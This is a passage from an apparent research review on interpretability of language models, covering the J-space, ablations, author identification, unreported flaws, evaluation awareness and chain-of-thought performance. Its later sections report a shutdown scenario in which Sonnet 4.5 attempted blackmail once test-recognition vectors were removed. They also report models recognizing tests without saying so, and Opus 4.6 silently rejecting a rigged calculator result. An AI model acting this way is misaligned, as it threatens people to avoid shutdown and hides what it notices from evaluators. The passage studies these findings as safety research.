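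Within a single calculation, some steps can use the J-space while others do not. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 has to compute 21 and then 42 to reach 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But replacing the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The researchers conclude that the model did the initial addition outside the J-space.

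That conclusion needs some caution because the lens handles numbers badly. In a separate experiment with swaps in simple factual prompts, the new answer ranked first in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The failed swaps can't show whether the model works with small numbers outside the J-space or its representations of them don't match the vectors for the corresponding words.

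### Naming a language and writing in it

The clearest evidence for automatic processing comes from tasks that need the same information but are affected differently by the same swap. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was evident but never stated. For each one, they asked it to name the language, answer questions that depended on the language, continue the text, and say whether a version with an inserted sentence in another language switched languages partway through.

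These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
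| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the direct question and to the questions about authors, greetings and currencies followed the swap in nearly every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. A weak intervention cannot explain this difference, because the same swap was strong enough to change the language the model named.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task. During continuation, the J-space contained the name of the language, but the model kept writing Spanish when that name changed. Someone who read only the J-space would have found the name of the right language in every task and might have concluded that the model was using that name each time.

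The researchers applied the swap to the tokens of the question. If they left the passage's tokens unchanged, the model could still attend to intact representations of Spanish there while it continued the text. Applying the swap to the passage as well would remove this doubt.

The model's success at detecting the inserted sentence is more surprising, since it had to answer a direct question. But the right answer was "yes" with and without the swap, so a model that tends to say "yes" would look equally unaffected. Some OpenAI models in the dispute over grammatical judgments had this bias. Useful controls would be to include passages without a foreign sentence and to ask the model which sentence was out of place.

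### Keeping count of characters

Line breaking gave a different pattern. In the experiment with eleven wrapped passages, where a swap changed the reported width but not the line breaks, the researchers also asked for the first letter of the width written as a word, and checked when numbers appeared in the lens readout. These are the results for the passage with a reported width of 46:

| Task | Numbers in the lens readout | Without the swap | With the swap |
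| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks at about the right column | Breaks at the same column |
| State the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

When answering the question about the first letter, the model never writes a number, so the numbers in the readout can't just be preparation for writing one. They appeared even more often than when the model had to state the length, presumably because it needed to keep the number available for another step.

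In the language experiment, the information was in the J-space but the continuation didn't depend on it. In the line-length experiment, the information entered the J-space only when a question required it. Dehaene and Naccache call this a neat demonstration that the same information can move from automatic to accessible processing on demand.

Exchanging the amounts of two vectors does very little if a hidden state contains almost none of either, so a swap during continuation could hardly have moved the line breaks. The altered answers show that the method works when the numbers are present. The better evidence about continuation is that the model placed its line breaks correctly while the numbers were missing from the readout.

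But the lens might have missed these representations. It reveals little of use in the first third of the layers, and the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that a probe could read the character count after the first layer. If Sonnet 4.5 also counts characters that early, much of the counting happens in layers where the lens can't show whether the count is in a reportable form. The researchers say they don't know whether early layers lack such representations or the lens fails to read them.

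The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone. The lens found the language in the J-space, so its lack of influence was not simply a detection failure. For line length, the researchers altered every position, so the model is less likely to have recovered the original number from unaltered J-space contents elsewhere.

### What changes when the question asks for a name

The researchers used the same method to study what happens to properties of a text that a model normally uses without naming. They gave Sonnet 4.5 identical passages, each preceded by one of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, and the other asked it to name a property that the prediction depended on.

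In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. The model predicted "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens readouts. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions in the passage. Similarly, "past" did not appear when the model had to continue a story in the past tense, but it did when the model had to say when the events took place.

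The researchers found the same pattern with dialect, register, tone and grammatical number. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect hardly appeared in the readouts unless the question asked for it. The passage was the same under both questions, so the difference must come from the question. But these are single examples of each property, so they can't show how often a property's name stays out of the J-space.

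A larger experiment measured the property and its name separately. It covered programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 items for each. For example, the model might read JavaScript code with the instruction to imagine that it is Python. The researchers looked for "python" in the lens readout and trained a probe to distinguish real Python from JavaScript. They removed the probe's J-space component so that it could only read what lay outside the J-space.

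The instruction raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that really had the other property moved the probe by three to six. The reverse also happened for some properties. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

This is relevant to control in Moors's sense, because an instruction could change what the model was disposed to say about the code but hardly changed its other representation of the programming language. Similarly, people who imagine that a French sentence is Spanish presumably still see French words. However, this doesn't fully reproduce Stroop's test, because an instruction to imagine something is not quite an instruction to stop processing what is there.

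### Removing much of the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out more generally which tasks need the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token. They tried three strengths, which affected different ranges of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing a word that the model was about to write would trivially change its output.

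They ran this ablation on a set of fourteen tasks, counting the mathematics problems twice because the model solved them both with and without written reasoning:

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Little or none |
| SQuAD | Find an answer in a passage | Little or none |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable | Little or none |
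| Sentiment | Classify the attitude of a text | Little or none |
| Odd one out | Pick the item that doesn't belong | Little or none |
| Two-step questions | Use an unspoken intermediate fact | Large drop |
| Translation | Put a text into another language | Large drop |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Large drop |
| Summarization | Write a summary | Large drop |
| Analogies | Complete an analogy | Large drop |
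| Caesar cipher | Decode text with shifted letters | Large drop |
| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Large drop |
| GSM8K, direct | Solve a maths word problem immediately | Clearly worse than with written steps |
| GSM8K, written steps | Solve the same problem with a chain of thought | Much more robust |

On the first five tasks, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or near its normal score even under the heaviest ablation. On the seven tasks with large drops, it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero.

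The GSM8K result fits the idea that a chain of thought replaces some of the J-space's function. It also rules out the simpler explanation that the other drops came from errors building up over long answers, because the ablation harmed written solutions less than direct ones, even though written solutions are longer.

At most positions in documents like those used for training, ablation disturbed next-token prediction much less than it disturbed answers to two-step questions. The exceptions often depended on an inference from the wider context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was more generic. So continuing a text is not automatic in every case.

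CoLA bears on whether models can state what they know about grammar, because the model has to answer a question about whether a sentence is acceptable. It managed this without its most active J-lens vectors, so not every answer to a direct question depends on them. The researchers' rule about likely next tokens may have helped, though, because it probably protected the words for the possible verdicts when the model had to choose one.

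A typical hidden state in the middle layers has about 25 active J-lens vectors, and the ablation removed ten, with exceptions for likely next tokens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing the procedure as deleting the J-space entirely. If a model can still do a task after the ablation, the task may not need the J-space, or the remaining vectors may be enough.

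### Is recalling a fact automatic?

The Anthropic researchers give one-step factual recall as an example of a task that doesn't need the J-space, and Anthropic also says the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. The drop on TriviaQA is hard to reconcile with this, since trivia questions test factual recall.

The researchers explain the pattern by distinguishing shallow classification, comparison and recall from recall or free writing that depends on inferred content. Trivia questions do often identify their subject indirectly, which can make them two-step. But the distinction is of limited use unless someone sorts the questions before the ablation. Otherwise, one can label recall shallow or inferential according to whether it survives the ablation.

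The tasks' format is another possible explanation. MMLU also requires a lot of knowledge, but it lists the possible answers. SQuAD provides a passage that contains the answer, and the other tasks on which performance held up also require only a choice. Nearly all the tasks on which performance fell require the model to produce something that isn't in the prompt. In the debate over auxiliary task demands, this would count as an auxiliary demand, and the ablation may have impaired the model's ability to meet it more than the knowledge behind the answer.

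Evaluators could test this by giving the model the same trivia questions with and without four answer choices. If the drop disappeared when the choices were listed, the difference between TriviaQA and MMLU would mostly be due to format. If the drop remained, evaluators could compare questions that name their subject with questions that only describe it.

The swaps are more direct evidence that not all one-step recall is automatic. The prompt "The capital of France is" names the country, so the model only has to recall a single fact. When the researchers swapped the J-space concept "France" for "China", the model answered "Beijing". The same swap also changed its answers about the country's language and continent to Chinese and Asia, so recall of these facts depends on the J-space concept.

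The model may be able to recall facts in more than one way. If "France" were ablated from its J-space, simple recall could survive because the model could perhaps still use another representation of the word. Swapping "France" for another country would still lead the model to answer about the wrong country. Ablation would then test whether the model needs a representation for a task, while a swap would test whether it normally uses that representation.

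### Resisting an answer and doing two things at once

To put automatic and controlled processing in conflict, psychologists prime a person with a word and then ask for any other word. The primed word can come to mind without deliberate thought, but avoiding it takes control. The Anthropic researchers adapted this by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one version they asked Sonnet 4.5 to name the country, and in the other they asked it to name a different one.

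The experiment used 63 items that the model normally handled well under both instructions. When the researchers removed the vector for the implied concept from the early part of the J-space's working range, the model could still name the concept but failed to avoid it about five times as often as before. Removing the vector from late layers made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction.

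The model therefore needed the early representation to avoid naming the country, but not to name it. The same concept can play different roles at different depths, so it is too simple to say that a task either needs the J-space or doesn't. Removing the vector of another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect on avoidance, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

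A test with simultaneous tasks comes closer to Shiffrin and Schneider's measure of load. The model copied a fixed sentence while concentrating on two things, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. The researchers looked for both in the lens readouts of the copied tokens.

At tokens where a fruit or animal concept appeared among the top ten entries, a concept of the other kind did too with a probability of 0.46, close to the 0.53 in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. A concept and an arithmetic result rarely appeared together, with a probability of 0.09 compared with 0.29 in the control. The arithmetic result still reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task.

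Dehaene and Naccache interpret this as a moderate loss of performance and a sign of limited capacity. But the experiment measured whether the result appeared in the lens, and the model never had to write it down. It may have calculated 7 in some of the remaining trials without the lens showing it. The interference also depends on the kind of task, since two concepts could occupy the same tokens with almost none.

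Copying itself seems to require very little processing capacity. In a related experiment with 40 concepts, the model copied its sentence perfectly in every trial, whether it was told to think about the concept or not to think about it. A similar design could test other skills. If a model continued wrapped text while doing silent arithmetic, and its line breaks stayed accurate as the arithmetic got harder, line breaking would be efficient in Moors's sense.

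### How far the results reach

The central experiments are small, with only eight and eleven passages. Even if a swap changed the continuation in none of eight representative passages, the true rate of change could be as high as about 31% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For eleven passages, the figure is about 24%. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the contrast between tasks, because some answers changed almost every time. But the passages can't show how widely the pattern holds across languages, text types and skills.

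The lens is also limited to single tokens. The researchers could not turn a question about Tchaikovsky into one about Beethoven by swapping the vectors for the first tokens of their names. Making the swap with an experimental lens for whole words changed the nationality the model gave from Russian to German. Someone using only the standard lens might have concluded that the model didn't need a reportable representation of the composer.

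A more basic problem with the word "automatic" is that, under the independence criterion, automatic tasks don't need the J-space by definition. The researchers also expected practised tasks to bypass the J-space, and chose examples in which the difference between automatic and flexible tasks seemed clear. To test whether automatic tasks bypass the J-space, evaluators would have to classify tasks in advance by some other measure, such as the effect of load, and then intervene. The researchers say they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

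Anthropic researchers ran all the main experiments on Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of Claude models to check the results. Anthropic has released its code, the prompts and a demonstration of the lens on open models, so others can look for the same contrasts in other models, using more passages and tasks of their own. A failure to find them would not necessarily refute the results for Claude, since a smaller open model may organize the same information differently.

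Dehaene and Naccache bring expertise from outside the company, but their commentary is not an independent replication. They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of its lead researchers, while it was in progress, and some of the experiments came out of that exchange. They acknowledge using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with their first draft. They also have a theoretical stake in the outcome, because they helped develop global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialized unconscious processes and that information becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to all of them.

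They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, and think the split between deliberate reasoning in the J-space and automatic processing outside it closely parallels the human case. They are more cautious about capacity. The roughly 25 active vectors outnumber the three or four items that people typically hold in working memory, but many of the vectors express aspects of the same idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

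Their theory also predicts ignition, a sudden switch to one interpretation of an ambiguous stimulus. Their first draft listed ignition as missing. The Anthropic researchers later blended the representations of two country names in varying proportions and fed the blends into ordinary sentences. In early layers the hidden states changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about layer 38 they jumped to one country or the other. The part of the hidden states outside the J-space switched similarly but less sharply, so the switch is not unique to the J-space.

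Another of their suggestions led to a test of automatic prediction. The model received sequences in which the first word determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". The number of words in between varied. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. Next-word prediction may therefore be automatic over short distances and less so over long ones.

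Dehaene and Naccache also propose a test that researchers already use with patients. People repeatedly hear a series such as AAAAB. The B breaks the local run of A's but fits the overall pattern, so AAAAA becomes surprising. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the brain can track the local transitions even in sleep or coma, but tracking the overall pattern requires consciousness. Running the test on a model with and without its J-space would avoid the circular definition, because the division between the two kinds of prediction comes from research on people.

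## What do models notice in a text without being asked?

The J-space experiments tested properties that researchers asked about in at least one condition, such as a passage's language or line width. Texts also carry a lot of information that no user asks about, such as who wrote them or whether they contain a mistake. Studies of what models do with this information support three different claims, which are easy to confuse.

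Suppose a user who writes with British spelling asks for a cake recipe. If someone asks the model where the user comes from, it may well answer "Britain", which is identification on request. The model may also represent the user's nationality when it has only been asked for the recipe, which is unprompted representation. If that representation then leads the model to give the flour in grams, that is also unprompted influence.

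A correct answer is enough to show that a model can identify a feature of a text. To show that the model represents the feature without being asked, researchers have to find the information in its hidden states, or in text it writes, when nobody has raised the subject. To show that the representation influences behaviour, they have to show that behaviour changes when the representation changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's continuation of a Spanish passage, for example, did not change when the language named in its J-space changed.

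### Naming the author of a text

In 2023, most privacy research on language models dealt with the risk of someone extracting memorized training data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied whether models could instead infer personal attributes from a text they were given. They concluded that models could do this at a scale nobody had reached before, and that neither anonymizing the text nor the models' alignment training protected people effectively. The study shows that models can identify personal attributes for someone who wants the information, but it doesn't show what they register about an ordinary user.

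Naming a text's author is harder than inferring an attribute of the author, so researchers usually supply a list of candidates. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method for computer code that runs a tournament between small groups of candidate authors. With hundreds of authors and one reference sample for each, the method named the right author about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

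Current models can often manage without candidates, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or samples of anyone's writing. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Texts | Correctly named |
| --- | --- |
| Stories by authors with over a million ratings on Goodreads | 15 of 15 |
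| Peer reviews for Nature journals | 78% |
| Comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a year | 69% |
| Anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference | 55% |
| Research papers on arXiv (at least one author) | 46% |

The model can't have memorized these texts, because the 15,000 conference reviews and their writers' names were never public and the other texts appeared after its training data ended. But it does rely on having read other work by the same people. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only each author's name and asked how well it knew them. It correctly attributed 92% of stories by authors it claimed to know well, 20% of those by authors it called moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by authors it did not know. The skill is closer to recognizing a familiar voice than to deducing an identity from clues. The high rates in the table partly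 reflect the choice of prolific or famous writers.

The prompt required the models to name somebody even when unsure, so they also named many wrong people. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

A model could also recognize an author by subject matter instead of style. Opus 5.5 identified none of the Reddit users who had not posted in the same forum before, which would make sense if it partly matched topics to people. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about style, without asking a model anything. The researchers trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors, and each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book to R. P. Thompson rather than L. F. Baum,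 who was originally credited. Since both wrote about Oz, shared characters and places can't easily explain that result. It suggests that recognizing an author helps a model predict text, so training should encourage the skill. But each of these models was trained on only one author, so the study can't show whether a general model tracks authorship unprompted.

Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, as many as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. A model could rely on dates, since a text from 2015 can't come from a chatbot. Opus 5.5 used this argument in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. It also used the argument for some texts that combined a person's ideas with an AI's prose, and on those its accuracy about who wrote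 the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The model therefore cited dates in its explanations, but they didn't decide its answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described carrying when it added two numbers, but did not use it.

These tests don't show that recognizing an author is automatic, even by the no-writing criterion, because the prompt asks for a list of observations and a written argument. One result hints that familiar authors need little deliberation. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated very familiar, accuracy was 88% at low reasoning effort and 89% at the maximum, while for those it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. Asking for the name alone, with reasoning switched off, would be a better test.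 To test whether a model recognizes a reviewer without being asked, researchers would have to look for the reviewer's name in the model's hidden states while it summarizes the review.

### What appears in hidden states during reading

The Jacobian lens can provide evidence that a model represents things in a text without being asked about them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents several examples from Sonnet 4.5. When the model read a piece of code, the lens showed that it had registered a bug. When it read the raw sequence of a fluorescent protein, the readout concerned the protein's biological function, whereas the tuned lens showed only the next letter of the sequence. When it read a set of suspicious search results, the readout identified a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

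Such examples are striking but easy to over-interpret. The lens produces a list of words for every token at every layer, and someone who already knows about the bug will search those lists for words that fit. A stronger test would use many pairs of programs that differ only in whether they contain the bug, and a person who hasn't seen the code would sort the readouts.

In one experiment closer to this design, a user mentions taking either 1,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user has requested anything, the readout included "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. The base model's readout was about the same for both doses, with words such as "pain" and "feels".

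The researchers found similar reactions in nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement and ten that described a hazard, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. For each prompt, they fixed a separate set of words to look for. The base model also represented these reactions, but typically only once it had begun to answer. Post-training therefore seems to make the assistant's reaction start earlier, while the model is still reading the message. The prompts were few and written to provoke a reaction, so the results can't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

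Finding these representations does not show that they influence the answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The readout contained many words like "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model ignored the reports in its reply and described invented progress in the field instead. The researchers conclude that it left the reports out because it had recognized the manipulation. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the model would have mentioned the reports if the representation had been removed.

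In another transcript, a user wrote to Claude Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. Nobody had asked about the user's nationality, but the model evidently acted on a guess. Two tools gave different results about when it formed that guess. A natural-language autoencoder, which translates hidden states into sentences, indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. The Jacobian lens showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka". The lens misses some representations, and the autoencoder can produce descriptions with no basis in the hidden state, so a single transcript isn't enough to determine which result was right.

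### Flaws that never reach the answer

Models can also note a problem in writing and then leave it out of their answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with 654 images, each paired with an instruction that looks reasonable but has a flaw. One instruction is to turn off the computer and put it away, but there are several computers on the desk. Another is to name the brand of a lipstick from a web page that gives two different brands.

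The researchers tested six models that accept images, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They presented each instruction without comment, then asked a yes-or-no question about the flaw. In a third version, they gave the instruction again and asked the model to put its reasoning and its final answer in separately marked parts. Another model judged whether each part acknowledged the flaw. GPT-4o achieved these scores:

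| Flaw | Ordinary response | Direct question | Reasoning part | Answer part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing object | 44.4% | 90.1% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| Several possible objects | 37.0% | 95.1% | 21.0% | 8.6% |
| Contradictory information | 32.4% | 28.7% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| Impossible task | 31.6% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 26.6% |
| All | 35.4% | 65.1% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its answer in only 17.7%. A test that scored only the answer would have missed more than half of the flaws the model had written down. The gap was smaller for o3 (28.0% and 13.5%), and there was almost no gap for the four open models, because they rarely mentioned the flaws in either place.

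Yan and colleagues call the reasoning part internal recognition, but the prompt requested that text and a user could read it. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o can raise a flaw without being asked about it, but it is not direct evidence about the model's hidden states. It is also doubtful that the model was suppressing flaws it had detected. In its ordinary responses, where it didn't have to separate reasoning from answer, it acknowledged 35.4% of the flaws, not far below 40.9%. The format may have led it to put caveats in one part and instructions in the other. Scoring only the answer can thus understate what a model noticed, by an amount that depends on what the evaluator counts as the answer.

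The direct questions are meant to show that the models could identify the flaws all along. However, every item had a flaw, so the correct answer was always "no" when models were asked if an object was present, and always "yes" when they were asked if the page contained a contradiction. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 96% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions, as you would expect from a model that nearly always says "no". This bias can't explain o3's results, since o3 scored at least 75% on all four kinds of flaw.

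Requiring the models to ask the user a question before proceeding had the largest effect. GPT-4o then asked about the flaw in 96% of cases and o3 in 95%. But the requirement itself suggests that something is unclear. When asking was optional, GPT-4o asked in 52% of cases and o3 in only 14%, although nearly all these questions were relevant. Testing flawless images as well would have shown whether the models also invent problems when they have to ask.

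GPT-4o and o3 are several generations old, but newer models can also fail to report what they notice. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. An evaluation that scored only the answer would give the model full marks and miss that it had silently rejected the calculator's result.

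### Recognizing a test

Evaluators especially want to know whether a model can tell when it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. They can ask the model, search its written reasoning for spontaneous remarks about tests, or train a probe on its hidden states. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked the models about this after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. However, the rate at which they spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Judged by these mentions alone, the newer model would have seemed to recognize fewer tests.

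*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast between what models mention and what probes detect. In each of six models, more than 93.9% of 3,000 responses contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. Yet linear probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, even in base models, and became considerably more accurate after the first stage of post-training.

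The methods disagree partly because each one measures something besides recognition. A question can prompt the model to work out an answer it had not already considered, just as a question about part of speech brought the word "adjective" into Sonnet 4.5's J-space. A model that suspected every conversation of being a test would also identify every test, so researchers also need to ask about real conversations. Needham and colleagues asked about both in 2025 and found that leading models distinguished tests from real conversations well above chance.

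A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and training can change how often it mentions tests without changing how often it recognizes them. The rate of spontaneous mentions is therefore only a lower bound on recognition. Probes can overestimate recognition, because test questions often look different from real requests. They may list answer options, for instance, and a probe can learn that difference even if the model has no concept of a test. A probe's accuracy also measures how well it separates two sets of prompts, so it can't be compared directly with a percentage of mentions.

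Researchers lack a reliable label for each prompt showing whether the model recognized the test at the time. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents. These described a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed remarks about tests from Qwen's reasoning but kept the symbol.

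When a system prompt identified it as one of these models, it wrote the symbol in 99.7% of answers to MMLU's exam questions and 14.8% of answers to real users. The rate was only 5.0% for harmful requests from a safety benchmark, but rose to 94.3% when the prompt announced an evaluation. The model therefore writes the symbol in response to the mention of an evaluation as well as the look of the text. Without the announcement, it mainly writes the symbol when the text looks like an exam question.

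The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states using ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, and a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. None of these methods predicted it reliably. The label may partly explain the failure, because the model could have learned to link exam questions with the symbol without using any broader concept of a test. But some probes had been fitted to reasoning in which the original model remarked on exam-like questions, so they should have detected that cue.

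The results with Claude models are more encouraging. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calculates a score for Opus 4.6 from how strongly the lens shows "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the score in all eleven sets of tests, significantly in eight. The score also distinguished moments that the natural-language autoencoder had flagged as recognition of a test from other moments, with an AUC of 0.85, but the autoencoder is itself an interpretability tool and could be making the same mistakes. Six of sixteen evaluations scored no higher on average than ordinary Claude conversations, so the score could not reliably tell a test from real use.

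The best evidence that unprompted recognition influences behaviour comes from a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut the model down that day and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readout. When the researchers removed the vectors for 28 such words and word fragments, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs in which the model attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

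The drop in remarks about tests was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had removed vectors that make the model more likely to say such things. The blackmail is more informative, since nothing in the method makes a model more likely to threaten anyone. Removing 28 unrelated vectors would help check whether the blackmail came from general damage to the model. The model still refused to blackmail the executive in 93% of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognizing the test.

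Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found weaker effects. When they inserted or deleted remarks about tests in the written reasoning of open models, the answers changed little or not at all. This is compatible with the stronger effects found elsewhere if the models recognized the tests anyway, because deleting a sentence from the reasoning does not remove the representation that produced it.

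## When does reasoning step by step make a model perform worse?

Many current assistants write out a chain of thought before they answer, and evaluators often test them only that way. If a model does some things better without written reasoning, such tests understate what it can do. An evaluator can check this by giving the model the same items with and without written reasoning. A good score without written reasoning is enough to meet the no-writing criterion. If the score is lower with written reasoning, testing only in that mode would miss part of the competence. The drop may also suggest that the model uses a different process in each mode, but it can have several other causes.

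The comparison works only if the model doesn't reason in one of the two conditions. Evaluators can ask for an immediate answer, limit the answer to a few tokens, switch off the reasoning mode, or start the model's reply with an empty reasoning section. But some models keep reasoning even when told to answer directly, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

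### Where written reasoning helps

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of scores with and without a chain of thought from 110 papers. On average, a chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU's exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

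Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Written reasoning mainly helped with carrying it out. This makes sense because a long calculation can need more steps than one forward pass allows.

These models are now old, but the result is a useful baseline. Written reasoning made little difference on average outside mathematics and logic, so a large drop in performance needs an explanation.

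Even where reasoning helps, a model may not need it for most problems. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested ChatGPT models on problems with a tempting wrong answer, telling them to reply as briefly as possible without explaining. The models did better when they could reason, but they still solved a great majority without reasoning.

### Learning an artificial grammar

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for drops in model performance on six tasks where deliberation makes people worse. One is artificial grammar learning. People who have seen strings of letters from an invented grammar can often tell which new strings belong to it but can't say how. In some studies, though not all, people did worse when told to look for the rules.

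Each grammar in the experiment is a map of six points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a valid string. Liu and colleagues generated 100 such maps. For each one, they gave a model 15 valid strings of up to eight letters, then asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 44 test strings per map were valid. The other half were valid strings with one letter changed so that no path could spell them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model had to either answer only "Yes" or "No", with a limit of ten tokens, or reason before answering.

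| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Among the models tested both with and without reasoning, GPT-4o did by far the best without it and also lost the most when using it. The paper's largest drop, 36.3 points, is less informative because it may partly reflect differences between two models. The researchers couldn't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview, so they compared it with GPT-4o.

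In one of its failures, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that all 15 examples had seven letters, although only six of them did, and then rejected the valid string DGBDQC because it had six letters. Counting letters is hard for a model that reads tokens, and the task didn't require it. In this case, written reasoning added an auxiliary demand that an immediate answer would have avoided. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC also occurs somewhere in the examples, and a model might well detect that without counting.

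When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look at neighbouring pairs, its accuracy with reasoning rose only to 68.4%. A more elaborate method, in which the model wrote five lines of thought and voted on the best, also helped very little. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on simpler grammars, from 88.6% to 76.6% with five points on the map and from 83.7% to 66.5% with four. With three points, GPT-4o was perfect with or without reasoning.

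GPT-4o's drop in performance is therefore fairly robust, but it is less clear how the model does so well without reasoning. Changing one letter often creates a pair of adjacent letters that never occurs in the examples, so a model could do well only by detecting unfamiliar pairs. An evaluator could test this with a short program that rejects any string containing a new pair, or with invalid strings made entirely of familiar pairs. If GPT-4o did no better than the program, it would still have an automatic competence, but a narrower one than learning a grammar.

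### Other tasks on which thinking harms people

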